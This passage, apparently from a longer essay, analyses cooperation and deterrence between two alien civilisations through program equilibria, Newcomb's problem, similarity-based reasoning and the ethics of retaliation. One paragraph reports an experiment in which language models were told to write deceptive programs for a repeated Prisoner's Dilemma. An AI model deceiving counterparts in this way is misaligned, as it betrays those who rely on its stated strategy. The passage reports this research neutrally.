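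Suppose B submits this program and A submits one that always defects. With probability *e*, B cooperates without simulating A, and A gets 4. Otherwise, B sees A defect in the simulation and defects, so A gets 1. A's expected payoff is 4*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 3*e*. If A always cooperates, B always does too, and A gets 3. Cooperating is better when 1 + 3*e* < 3, or *e* < 2/3. At *e* = 0.01, A gets 1.03 by always defecting.

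A might hope to do better by defecting only some of the time. Let *x* be the probability that A's program cooperates. B's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*. Since B's cooperation is worth 3 to A, and defecting is worth a further 1, A's expected payoff is

3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*x*] + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*x*.

If *e* is below 2/3, this rises with *x*, so A should always cooperate. An evidential reasoner uses the same condition, which is that cooperating must raise the probability of B's cooperation by more than 1/3. Here it raises that probability by 1 − *e*. Because A's program now causes the increase, causal and evidential reasoners agree.

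Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes cooperates with defectors, which lowers its expected payoff against them from 1 to 1 − *e*, but it doesn't have to prove anything. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove much about a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, though one can still run it. A civilisation's decision-making is probably closer to such a program than to a few lines of code.

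The method fails with three civilisations. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2(1 − *e*) new ones on average, so for small *e* they multiply and may never finish. A could instead simulate only one of the others, picked at random. But if A sees C defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether C defected first or was punishing B for an earlier defection, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

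Cooper and colleagues get round this by having each program draw a random number of past "rounds" and then simulate every player in each one. The programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game in which everyone can see who defected first. If all the programs can read the same random sequence, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without a shared sequence they can sustain fewer outcomes, and Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs then cannot sustain every outcome that programs comparing texts can.

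### Too many equilibria

Letting the players read each other's programs makes cooperation possible without ruling out defection. If B submits a program that always defects, A can do no better than defect, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable payoffs that give each side at least what it can guarantee itself, which for A and B is 1. Suppose B always cooperates and A cooperates half the time, so that A gets 3.5 and B gets 1.5. Programs can sustain this arrangement by defecting at any departure from it, because B would get only 1 by refusing. B would prefer the same arrangement with the roles reversed. If each side submits the program for the arrangement it prefers, both programs defect. Toughness can be an advantage in this contest, unless the two sides find a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to the game that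 is certain to leave neither of them worse off.

Selection might favour the cooperative equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues calculated what happens when each of eight programs meets each of the others, using A's and B's payoffs less 1, which makes no strategic difference. They found three groups of equilibria. In one, both sides always cooperate, in another, both always defect, and in the third, they both cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture of the eight ended up cooperating fully, as did 97.5% of populations drawn from a larger set of ten programs.

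The outcome depends partly on which programs were included. It also depends on repeated selection, which a single meeting between A and B doesn't provide. The result would apply to A and B only if earlier encounters had already eliminated civilisations with worse programs.

### Reading the program that will actually run

Everything so far assumes that each side reads the program that will actually decide the other's move. But B could publish FairBot and let a different program control its fleet. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this possibility can undo all the gains. If each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move, and neither side picks its program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so A and B return to mutual defection.

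This gives Binmore's objection a precise form. The key question is whether the information A reveals depends on what A will do in the real encounter. If B can only test A's program on sample cases, A can submit one that behaves perfectly in every test and defects in the real encounter. Testing works only if A's program can't distinguish the two. In experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation rose with transparency over almost the whole range between no access and full access.

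LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-off dilemmas, and answer "in a word, no, not yet". They note that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial and that the proofs might take impossibly long to find. They think governments and corporations resemble their programs more than individual people do, but they don't think their theorems apply straightforwardly even there.

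Reading a program is hard even when nobody is hiding anything. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's source code, but the top three did not use that code and played at random.

Language models have since become fairly good at this kind of reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that use randomness. In a second experiment, copies of one model wrote programs to play against each other, and the copies told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents. In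 a simulated population playing the repeated dilemma, however, both the deceptive type and an openly cooperative type were stable. These experiments are weak evidence about a single meeting like A's and B's, because the programs played ten rounds at a time and, after the first exchange, mostly relied on the history of play instead of each other's code.

Glass models first contact between two species, one far more advanced, using strategies written in plain prose instead of code. The stronger species reads a description of the weaker one's strategy, then either shares a prize equally or takes all of it. A language model decides what each strategy implies. In a tournament of nine strategies, each played both roles against all the others. The winner shared with exactly those that would share with it, while "always share" and "always take" finished last.

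Sharing required only a small sacrifice in this game, since a species gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. (A and B each gain three times as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating.) The stronger species also had a reason to share only because its strategy would take the weaker role in other rounds. A species certain that it would never meet a stronger one could take everything, as in Oesterheld's case of civilisations that don't know their rank.

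One of the nine strategies, called Chivalry, treats each species as that species would treat an unconditional cooperator. It would take everything from PrudentBot, because PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators. So exploiting a harmless civilisation is safe only if nobody else who reads your program would punish you for it.

### Civilisations that can only guess

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated civilisations that try to predict each other but can't communicate or read each other's programs. In a Hobbesian trap, one side attacks because it fears the other will attack later.

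Each run has two civilisations. Each civilisation's technology grows along an S-shaped curve at its own speed and determines how far it can see and strike. At each step, one civilisation, picked at random, may attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a target that is within range and weaker than the attacker, and the destroyed civilisation starts again from nothing. Each side sees only noisy signs of the other's technology, and hiding makes these signs fainter. Being destroyed carries a reward of −1. Attacking carries a reward between −0.2 and 0.1, where a negative value mainly represents moral reluctance.

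Kuusela and Roy stop the regress of mutual prediction by assigning each civilisation a level of reasoning. A level-1 civilisation assumes the other side acts at random. A level-2 civilisation assumes the other side is at level 1. Each then does what is best given its beliefs. This isn't an equilibrium, because the beliefs don't have to be right. When two level-2 civilisations meet, each is wrong about how the other reasons.

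When attacking brought a positive reward, about half of all actions were attacks, typically because a strong civilisation kept striking a weak one. The share was about a quarter when the reward was zero, and attacks were very rare when it was negative.

Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilisation that might soon fall behind a weaker one.

| Cost of attacking | What the strong civilisation believes about the weak one | How often the strong one attacks |
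|---|---|---|
| None | It acts at random, or it reasons at level 1 and can also attack for free | Always |
| 0.1 | It acts at random | More often, the surer the strong one is of being overtaken |
| 0.1 | It reasons at level 1 and has the same reluctance to attack | Never |
| 0.1 | It reasons at level 1, but there is a 50% chance that it has no such reluctance | Up to about 23% of the time |

The 23% figure has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points, so although such attacks did occur, the simulations don't establish how common they are. The weak civilisation almost never hid when each side knew the other's values, but it hid about 30% to 50% of the time when they were uncertain.

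The table doesn't clearly support the title's suggestion that deeper reasoning makes the trap worse. When attacking carried a penalty of 0.1 and both sides knew it, the strong civilisation attacked at level 1 but not at level 2, because at level 2 it understood that the weak one would gain nothing by attacking. The strong civilisation attacked again when it became unsure of the weak one's values.

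A readable program could remove that doubt by showing what the weak civilisation will do once it is strong. However, the study can't show how much of the violence comes from the lack of readable programs, because its civilisations differ from A and B in other ways. They gain nothing from cooperating except survival, and their attacks arrive instantly and leave no survivors to strike back. Kuusela and Roy suggest that real civilisations might at least manage a simple message such as "I am not a threat". But a civilisation planning an attack would send the same message, so the message would reassure nobody unless it was harder to send falsely than truthfully.

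## Does the other side's prediction depend on what we choose?

Even if B predicts A's move perfectly, A may have no reason to cooperate. A needs to know whether B would choose differently if A did. The table shows what A can expect in choice (a), where both moves stay hidden until the end.

| What A is facing | Accuracy of the forecast | If A cooperates | If A defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-responding predictor | 100% | 0 | 1 |
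| Reciprocating predictor | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| Reciprocating predictor | 90% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| A rock with "cooperate" painted on it | No forecast | 3 | 4 |

Under causal, evidential and policy-based theories alike, A should defect against a best-responding predictor, because it always defects here, and against the rock, because it will "cooperate" whatever A does. The theories' recommendations differ only for the reciprocating predictors.

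A will seldom know which kind of predictor it has met. Let *w* be the probability that B reciprocates with accuracy *p*, and suppose that otherwise it best-responds. Cooperating is then worth 3*wp* and defecting 1 + 3*w*(1 − *p*), so an evidential reasoner cooperates when

*w*(2*p* − 1) > 1/3.

A functional reasoner does the same if B's accuracy comes from modelling that reasoner. At *p* = 0.9, A has to be about 42% sure that B reciprocates. Even if B always predicts correctly, A has to be more than one-third sure, so evidence of B's forecasting skill can't lower the threshold below that.

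A policy-based reasoner would spare the rock in some circumstances. Suppose that 10% of the counterparts A might meet are rocks, and the rest are civilisations that cooperate only with those who would cooperate with them and with a rock. If A cooperates with everyone, it gets 3 from each. If it exploits rocks, it gets 4 from each rock and 1 from everyone else, which averages 1.3. With these payoffs, sparing rocks is the better policy if they make up less than two-thirds of the population. But this assumes that all the others care how A treats rocks, and A would need some evidence of that.

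### When a selfish predictor reciprocates

The order of moves can make even a best-responding predictor's action depend on A's choice. In choice (b), B moves first and A sees the move before replying. If B expects A to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. B defects against an exploiter, to get 1 instead of 0, and against a civilisation that always cooperates, to get 4 instead of 3. B doesn't have to value reciprocity to cooperate here, but A has to be ready to answer defection with defection.

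B may also cooperate without reading A closely. If B estimates from the behaviour of similar civilisations that A is 50% likely to repay, cooperating is worth 1.5 to B and defecting is worth 1, so B cooperates. A functional reasoner would exploit this cooperation, just as it would exploit a B that judged A by its lineage.

So B has to be able to tell this particular A from one that looks the same from outside but would betray B. Being able to tell peaceful civilisations from warlike ones in general isn't enough. An A that would repay cooperation has an incentive to make itself easy to read, but an exploiter has an incentive to seem so. An exploiter could even arrange to cooperate only with civilisations perceptive enough to find a password buried in its archives. Civilisations that read it carefully could then trust it, while careless ones would lose everything.

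### Is a similar prisoner as good as a predictor?

Lewis argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. If he is right, A can face a Newcomb problem without a forecaster, because B's resemblance to A is enough. Sobel accepts this for some dilemmas and denies it for others. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, explains that Sobel's denial depends on why a player expects the other to make the same choice.

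Suppose A is 99% sure that it will cooperate, because it knows its own traditions, and 99% sure that B will, because B's religion requires it. If the two choices are independent, A should be about 98% sure that they will match. But if A defected, the chance that B had cooperated would still be 99%. Cooperating is then worth 2.97 to A and defecting 3.97, so even an evidential reasoner defects.

Badici grants that such cases exist but doesn't think they refute Lewis, for whom a good replica is one that reasons as I do. Two players who reach the same decision for unrelated reasons aren't good replicas of each other, even if they are sure their choices will match. This seems right as a reading of Lewis. It also means A can't establish the resemblance from a record of matching choices, and has to find out something about how B thinks.

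José Luis Bermúdez, another philosopher whose arguments Badici examines, claims that a Prisoner's Dilemma cannot also be a Newcomb problem. He argues that one prisoner's choice can serve as a prediction of the other's only if both are confident that they are alike enough to simulate each other. But then both would regard the two outcomes in which they choose differently as practically impossible, and they would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires them to take all four outcomes seriously.

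Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. For Lewis, some potentially predictive process must determine whether the million arrives, and the other prisoner's choice is such a process even if it predicts badly. A's and B's payoffs support this reply, because the causal and evidential answers start to differ when the chance that the two moves match passes 2/3, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance that they don't.

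The reply is weaker when the gain from betrayal is nearly as large as the gain from the other side's cooperation. In one of Badici's examples, the opaque box holds $1,100 instead of $1,000,000, and the transparent box still holds $1,000. The theories then conflict only if the predictor's reliability exceeds 0.9545, which means a mismatch is less than 5% likely.

Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also judges Bermúdez's argument unsound and sides with Lewis. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, denies altogether that the two problems are the same. Part of the dispute is about what to call a Newcomb problem. Lewis was willing to use the name even when the replica is so unreliable that every theory recommends defecting. Badici acknowledges that if the name is reserved for cases where the theories conflict, some Prisoner's Dilemmas don't qualify.

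Bermúdez later argued that Newcomb's problem isn't a game, because the predictor isn't a player. In his view, it already knows what the chooser will do, its response is automatic, and it has no preferences among the outcomes. Badici replied that a reliable predictor can still be wrong, that it could have acted otherwise, and that it at least prefers true predictions to false ones.

That preference for truth makes Newcomb's predictor unlike B. A predictor that cares only about being right does best by matching whatever the chooser does, so best-responding and reciprocating are the same for it. B, however, does best by defecting against a cooperator. Sobel argues that only some versions of Newcomb's problem are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In those versions, both the chooser and the predictor prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing. A predictor that cares only about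 accuracy is indifferent between these outcomes.

Suppose B has actually simulated A. Bermúdez's first objection then loses most of its force, because A only has to believe that B has a good model of it and acts on that model, not that B resembles it. If the model is nearly perfect, a mismatch is very unlikely, but the same is true of Newcomb's original predictor. Sobel's warning still applies, since B's predictive record could come from a population in which nearly everyone behaves alike. The objection about strategy becomes more serious, because a modeller with its own interests is certainly a player, and in choice (a) it will defect unless something makes reciprocating worthwhile.

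### Why would an alien decide as we do?

If B reasons as A does, it needs no incentive to reciprocate, because the considerations that lead A to cooperate also lead B to cooperate, even if B doesn't predict what A will do. If B instead models A, it can be very different from A, but it has to decide how to respond to its prediction. Similarity is also mutual, whereas B might model A very well while A knows almost nothing about B.

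Hofstadter uses a story to show why it is hard to exploit a counterpart who is like you. Two concerts are on the same evening. You can't bear to miss the first, so you hope that your friend Jane, whose taste is exactly like yours, will go to the second and tell you about it. The closer her taste is to yours, the more you would value her report, but the more likely she is to choose the first concert too. A civilisation that hopes to defect while its twin cooperates has the same problem.

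Alien bodies don't in themselves prevent the other side from reasoning as we do, since Lewis would accept even beads on an abacus as a replica of a person. The shared reasoning needn't be good, because two sides can be prone to the same kinds of irrationality. But some similarities give neither side evidence about the other's choice. If A and B both decide by tossing a coin, they may be identical in every other way and still learn nothing about each other's move from their own.

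People who search for extraterrestrial signals already rely on some common ground. According to Massive Science, the astrophysicist Jason Wright looked for radio frequencies that a civilisation unfamiliar with human units might also single out, and based them on fundamental constants such as the speed of light. Such a frequency is a Schelling point, an option that parties who can't communicate may both choose because it stands out. Civilisations may also share strategic problems. If they all listen and none transmits, every search will fail. Physics World's *mutual detectability will improve the search for extraterrestrial civilizations* describes the astronomer Eamonn Kerins's game-theoretic framework for deciding which of two civilisations should send a message when neither is certain that the other exists.

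Choosing where to listen is a coordination problem, in which both sides gain by matching. Deciding whether to betray the other side is harder. With shared mathematics, A and B could draw up the same payoff table and prove that defection dominates, but they could still disagree about whether to follow dominance, just as human philosophers with the same mathematics disagree about Newcomb's problem.

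Different values could break the link even between civilisations that reason identically. If B cares about A's welfare, or about finishing ahead of A rather than about its own total, it faces a different problem from A's. B's history could matter as much, for instance if it once came close to extinction after trusting a neighbour. Oesterheld's argument for cooperation with distant civilisations allows for this because it needs only some like-minded ones in a very large universe, but the one A has met may not be among them.

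### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter tested his own argument on 20 friends for a column published in 1983. He sent them the same letter, asking each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. That one choice would apply in a game with each of the other 19. For each pair, mutual cooperation paid $3 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector got $5 and a lone cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

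He expected a majority to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to superrationality. One didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and another tossed a coin. A husband and wife chose differently. One defector had lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't find a justification.

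Scott Buresh, another defector, came close to using himself as a simulation of the others. He noticed he was inclined to cooperate about a third of the time and assumed he was typical, so he predicted six or seven cooperators. He calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. His prediction was almost exactly right. In effect, Buresh predicted the others accurately and chose his best response, so nobody could have won his cooperation by being predictable.

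With Hofstadter's payoffs, the evidential threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. Two players picked at random from the 20 made the same choice about 56% of the time. Even that figure doesn't show that their choices were linked, because a split of 14 to 6 always produces it, whatever the players' reasons. The experiment is evidence against the idea that intelligent people will all reach the same answer, but it doesn't measure how much one player's choice revealed about another's.

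Similarity between players can also spread distrust. In a variant proposed by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, each of 20 people sits in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter imagines a player who wavers slightly, realises that the others are probably wavering too, and becomes more doubtful as a result, until everyone pushes. He calls this "reverberant doubt". If the others decide independently, though, refraining has the higher expected payoff until each of them is about 11% likely to push.

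### Experiments on perceived similarity

*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) studied pairs of strangers who played one-shot games after a short encounter. The researchers used each player's impression of how similar the two were to predict the choices. They tested eight payoff tables from three games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does) and the Battle of the Sexes (both want to coordinate but prefer different arrangements).

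Their theory tells a player to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the perceived probability that both will choose alike exceeds a threshold. The formula is the same as the evidential reasoner's, so for A and B the threshold is 2/3. Fischer and Savranevski report that perceived similarity and the payoffs together determined which option people preferred. They also calculate that similarity can change the recommended choice in 57 of the 78 basic two-by-two games. In 21 of these it can change the choice for both players, and in the other 36 for only one.

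The theory is open to Sobel's objection because it assumes the other side is equally likely to match cooperation and defection. In the example of A's traditions and B's religion, that probability is 98%, so the theory would value cooperating at about 2.94 and defecting at 1.06, when defecting is really worth 3.97. Perceived similarity is a safe guide only if it reflects a similarity in how the two sides decide.

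It is also unclear why people cooperate more with those they see as similar. A person who already intends to cooperate may be more likely to see a stranger as similar. Fischer and Savranevski cite earlier experiments in which cues such as similar personality traits or a shared nationality increased cooperation, which suggests that similarity causes at least some of the effect. But people also tend to like those who resemble them, and someone who likes the other player may cooperate out of goodwill, which in A's terms would be a change in the payoffs.

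### Similarity signals to extraterrestrials

In *Identifying optimal decision making strategies*, Fischer and Avrashi (2024) apply the same theory to contact with extraterrestrials. They generated 100,000 two-by-two games with random payoffs from 0 to 100. For each game, they varied each side's belief about how similar the other was to itself, in 11 steps from 0 to 1. Each side then chose whichever option the theory recommended.

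Humans did best on average when they assumed a 50% chance of matching and the extraterrestrials assumed 100%. In 73% of the games, no other combination gave humans a higher payoff. Fischer and Avrashi therefore advise sending messages that signal complete similarity, such as an assortment of neutral images. They would leave out human goals, biology and history, which might reveal differences. For policy, they recommend more cautious rules.

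In A's and B's dilemma, the combination that did best in the simulation amounts to a successful deception. Humans assume a 50% chance that the extraterrestrials will match their choice, so they expect 1.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, and they defect. The extraterrestrials cooperate because they are certain that humans will match their choice. Humans get 4 and the extraterrestrials get 0. Fischer and Avrashi warn that similarity signals from space might have a strategic motive, and any civilisation that receives our signals has the same reason to be suspicious.

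The simulated extraterrestrials respond to similarity because Fischer and Avrashi programmed them to, following a theory developed for human players. Human experiments can't tell us whether real extraterrestrials would do the same. Two people who meet in a laboratory belong to one species and have usually had much the same upbringing, so each has good reason to treat the other as a rough copy. More experiments would show more about how people act on that similarity, but not whether we have any reason to treat an alien as a rough copy of us.

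A would learn more from B's dealings with other civilisations, if some of them had cooperated and others had defected. Suppose B cooperated with 80 of 100 cooperators and 60 of 100 defectors. The difference is 20 percentage points, short of the 33 that an evidential A needs. If B had cooperated with only 30 of the defectors, the difference would be 50 points, which is enough. A functional A would also want to see whether B distinguished between civilisations that had the same ancestry and reputation but later chose differently.

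Leslie (1991) describes a player who has faced the predictor 20,000 times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. The predictor has been right every time. This record would be very hard to explain by the player's background, because choosing this way weakens any connection between his background and his choice, and a predictor that relied on background would start making mistakes. A and B meet only once, so A can't run this test itself. A would have to rely on B's record with others, or inspect how B makes its forecasts and what it does with them.

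To find out whether B is like-minded, A would need to compare decisions that the two civilisations had made separately, before either knew of the other. The most informative would be decisions about problems on which intelligent people disagree, such as Newcomb's. If both had got the same answer to 507 divided by 13, A would learn nothing about whether B would betray it.

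## Is retaliation rational once deterrence has failed?

Suppose A cooperates, for whatever reason, and then finds that B has betrayed it, and nobody else is watching. A now faces choice (c), whether to retaliate. Let retaliation reduce A's payoff by *k* = 2, from 0 to −2, and B's by *h* = 3, from 4 to 1.

A causal reasoner does not retaliate after the betrayal, because retaliating yields −2 and not retaliating yields 0. An evidential reasoner makes the same choice, since it already knows what B did. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes retaliation in such cases as great harm done "for no useful purpose since it comes only after deterrence has failed".

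B can work this out in advance. If B expects A to do nothing, betrayal is worth 4 to it and cooperation 3. If B were sure that A would retaliate, betrayal would be worth only 1. So if B can predict that A will act sensibly after a betrayal, B has more reason to betray it. Theorists of nuclear deterrence have met the same difficulty. Zagare writes in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that one standard approach can explain the long peace only by assuming that states are rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

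### The cost of being a retaliator

A policy-based reasoner asks which rule A would do better to have, given that B may foresee it. Let *L* be what A loses when B betrays it, which is 3 here because A gets 0 instead of 3. Let *a* be the probability that B betrays A if A is known to retaliate, and *b* the probability if A is known not to. A's expected loss is *a*(*L* + *k*) if it retaliates and *bL* if it never does. With *b* at 0.9, the better rule depends on how far the threat of retaliation brings *a* below 0.9.

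| | If *a* = 0.1 | If *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of retaliating | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 |
| Expected cost of never retaliating | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Better policy | Retaliate | Never retaliate |

In general, retaliating is the better policy when

*a*/*b* < *L*/(*L* + *k*).

For A the right-hand side is 0.6, so the threat has to cut the risk of betrayal by more than 40%. If A lost 27 rather than 2 by retaliating, the threat would have to cut the risk by more than 90%.

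The values of *a* and *b* depend on how well B predicts and how far it acts on its predictions. Suppose B predicts whether A would retaliate, with accuracy *p*, and betrays A exactly when it expects no retaliation. Then *a* is 1 − *p* and *b* is *p*, and retaliating is the better policy when *p* is above 5/8. The left-hand column of the table shows this case with *p* = 0.9. Suppose there is also some chance that B will betray A whatever it predicts, perhaps because its rulers don't care what happens to them afterwards. With *p* still at 0.9, retaliating is the better policy only if that chance is below about 52%.

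B is a best-responding predictor in this example. Its selfishness made it certain to defect in choice (a), but also makes it possible to deter in choice (c).

A causal reasoner can agree with all these calculations and accept a loss to bind itself before B makes its forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a functional reasoner doesn't need binding commitments because it can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly". If B has modelled A's reasoning, A should retaliate even if it first considers the question after B betrays it. As in choice (b), the advice changes if B has judged A only by its ancestry or reputation, and a functional reasoner then does not retaliate.

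### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Philosophers addressed much of this question during the Cold War. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Bluffing is likely to fail, because the enemy would probably learn of it through leaks or espionage. A sincere intention to retaliate would very likely work. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people.

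Kavka argues that it can be right for this nation to form the intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks we hold that belief because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. But an intention to retaliate also affects what the enemy does, and if it deters the attack, the nation never retaliates. The nation may also want to have the intention while very much wanting never to act on it.

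A nation that is both rational and good can't form the intention to retaliate. To intend something rationally, one has to see sufficient reason for doing it, and this nation sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. Making a pledge to itself won't help. So Kavka concludes that it could be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves, for instance through re-education that leaves them valuing revenge above innocent lives. He compares this to putting a vengeful person or an automatic machine in charge of the weapons, except that the agent they appoint is their own future self. He also points out that an already vengeful nation might do wrong by reforming.

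A nation could bluff instead of corrupting itself, which might be easier. Kavka replies that it can do both, bluffing while it tries to become vengeful and continuing to bluff if it fails. He admits that bluffing is unpromising only in rare situations. Those situations would be much more common among civilisations that can simulate each other. If B has accurately simulated how A responds to betrayal, a bluff by A deters B no more than making no threat would.

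*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises the same difficulty without an enemy or innocent victims. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire is very good at reading intentions and pays tomorrow morning, before you are due to drink, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to.

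The puzzle still works with an imperfect mind-reader. Wapner (2024) notes that Kavka assumes a perfect one, and puts current estimates of lie detectors' accuracy at 70% to 80%, both for recognising truthful statements and for catching lies. At 75%, someone who sincerely says they will drink has a 75% chance of the million, and someone who lies about it has a 25% chance. The intention is then worth an extra $500,000 on average, and most people would accept a day's illness for that.

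### Does a rational threat justify carrying it out?

In his 1984 paper *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, then it is rational to retaliate. Retaliation would be irrational considered on its own, but Gauthier held that it is rational because forming the intention behind it was rational. He thought it inconsistent to accept a policy of deterrence but reject the acts it requires.

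Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, takes a similar position on permissibility, arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, argues that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would have no reason to strike back, not even self-interest. He had earlier concluded that it is wrong to form the intention to retaliate.

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis, 1984), Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. Forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, and he judges each on its merits. He finds it sad, but not contradictory, that an action one should perform may cause an action one shouldn't. He calls someone who forms the intention to retaliate in order to protect their country, and is now ready to massacre innocent people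 for nothing, "benefactor and fiend in one", and he doesn't think we need a single verdict on such a person.

Lewis also considers the argument, on Gauthier's side, that an intention includes some desire that would move you to carry it out. So if you manage to give yourself the intention to retaliate, you will want to retaliate, and acting on that desire will serve your ends. Lewis answers that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies one implanted desire that conflicts with the rest of what you want.

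Parfit concedes that Gauthier's reasoning may seem plausible when the disposition is trustworthiness, but he rejects it there as well. It seems less plausible for threats because a civilisation that carries out a failed threat gets nothing, whereas one that keeps its word to B has usually got something in return.

Lewis's view is consistent, but it doesn't give A a way to deter a good predictor. If A believes retaliation would be wrong, and will still believe this after a betrayal, it won't retaliate, and an accurate B will foresee that. To deter B, A would need to alter its values, build a machine, or find some other way to stop its later judgement from governing what it does. Schwarz suggests altering its values. A causal reasoner with "a vengeful streak" is seldom blackmailed, because potential blackmailers can see that it would rather ruin both sides than pay. If A valued hurting a traitor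 at more than 2, retaliation would be rational for it under causal decision theory, and B would know this. Like Schwarz's proposal for securing cooperation, this works by changing A's payoffs.

### What the betrayal proves

Ten years after defending retaliation, Gauthier changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) compares two stories about farmers. In one, you will help me with my harvest next week only if you believe that I will help you with yours the week after. I assure you that I will, and you help me. I would now do better to break my word, but keeping it still leaves me better off than if I had never given it. In the other story, we share the upkeep of a lane. You propose to leave it all to me, and I threaten to let the lane fall into disrepair if you do. If you do it anyway and I carry out the threat, I lose a lane that I would have been glad to maintain alone, so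 I am worse off than if I had never made the threat.

When an assurance works, I have to honour it at some loss to myself, but I only have to decide whether to carry out a threat if it has failed. Gauthier now argues that this failure gives me new knowledge, because I made the threat believing it was my best course and have learned that I was mistaken. Carrying it out anyway would mean ignoring what I know. He still thinks I should drink the toxin, because I am better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither.

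A policy theorist can reply that A can be betrayed without having misjudged the odds. In the left-hand column of the table, A expected B to betray it one time in ten, so a betrayal tells A only that it was unlucky. If A excused itself from retaliating whenever a threat failed, it would never retaliate, because threats that succeed require no retaliation. An accurate B would then expect A never to retaliate, and A's expected loss would be 2.7 instead of 0.5. The law raises a similar issue. Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, asks us to suppose that police catch more suspects under a rule that lets them carry out failed threats of deadly force than under one that lets them only threaten. The first rule's benefits then depend on the police sometimes using force after a threat has failed.

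Gauthier's argument also rules out some promises that he would like to keep. In one of his examples, you and I are farmers, and I get 5 if neither of us helps the other. If we help each other, I have an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, so my expected payoff is 6.4. I promise to help you, you help me, and then I turn out to be unlucky. By Gauthier's new reasoning, I may break my promise because keeping it would leave me worse off than if I had never made it. But you can foresee this, so you refuse to help, because you would get 9 without an agreement and can expect only 8 from a partner who will back out 20% of the time. Anyone who thinks I should be able to make and keep this risky promise has a reason to doubt that a bad outcome justifies abandoning a plan that was good when I made it.

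Sometimes A does learn something about B from being betrayed. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be the responsive predictor from the left-hand column or a civilisation that betrays 90% of those it meets, whatever it expects of them. On average *a* is then 0.5, so A's expected loss is 2.5 if its policy is to retaliate and 2.7 if it never retaliates. A adopts the policy of retaliating. If B then betrays it, the probability that B was never open to deterrence rises to 90%. If A recalculated with that figure, its expected loss from retaliating would be 4.1, and it would drop the policy. An updateless A keeps to the original figures, because a responsive B would have foreseen the change of mind. This is consistent, but it commits A to losing 2 to punish a rival that its threat very probably could never have influenced. People who find the updateless answer absurd in MacAskill's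 Bomb case will find it absurd here for the same reason.

Gauthier offers a compromise for civilisations that make many threats. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating in one case may lose money, even allowing for the firm's reputation, but Gauthier thinks it is still rational if the firm is better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose A meets ten rivals, none of which ever hears about the others. Without a policy of retaliation, A expects nine betrayals and a loss of 27. With the policy, it suffers one betrayal, and carrying out the threat brings its total loss to 5, so it should retaliate.

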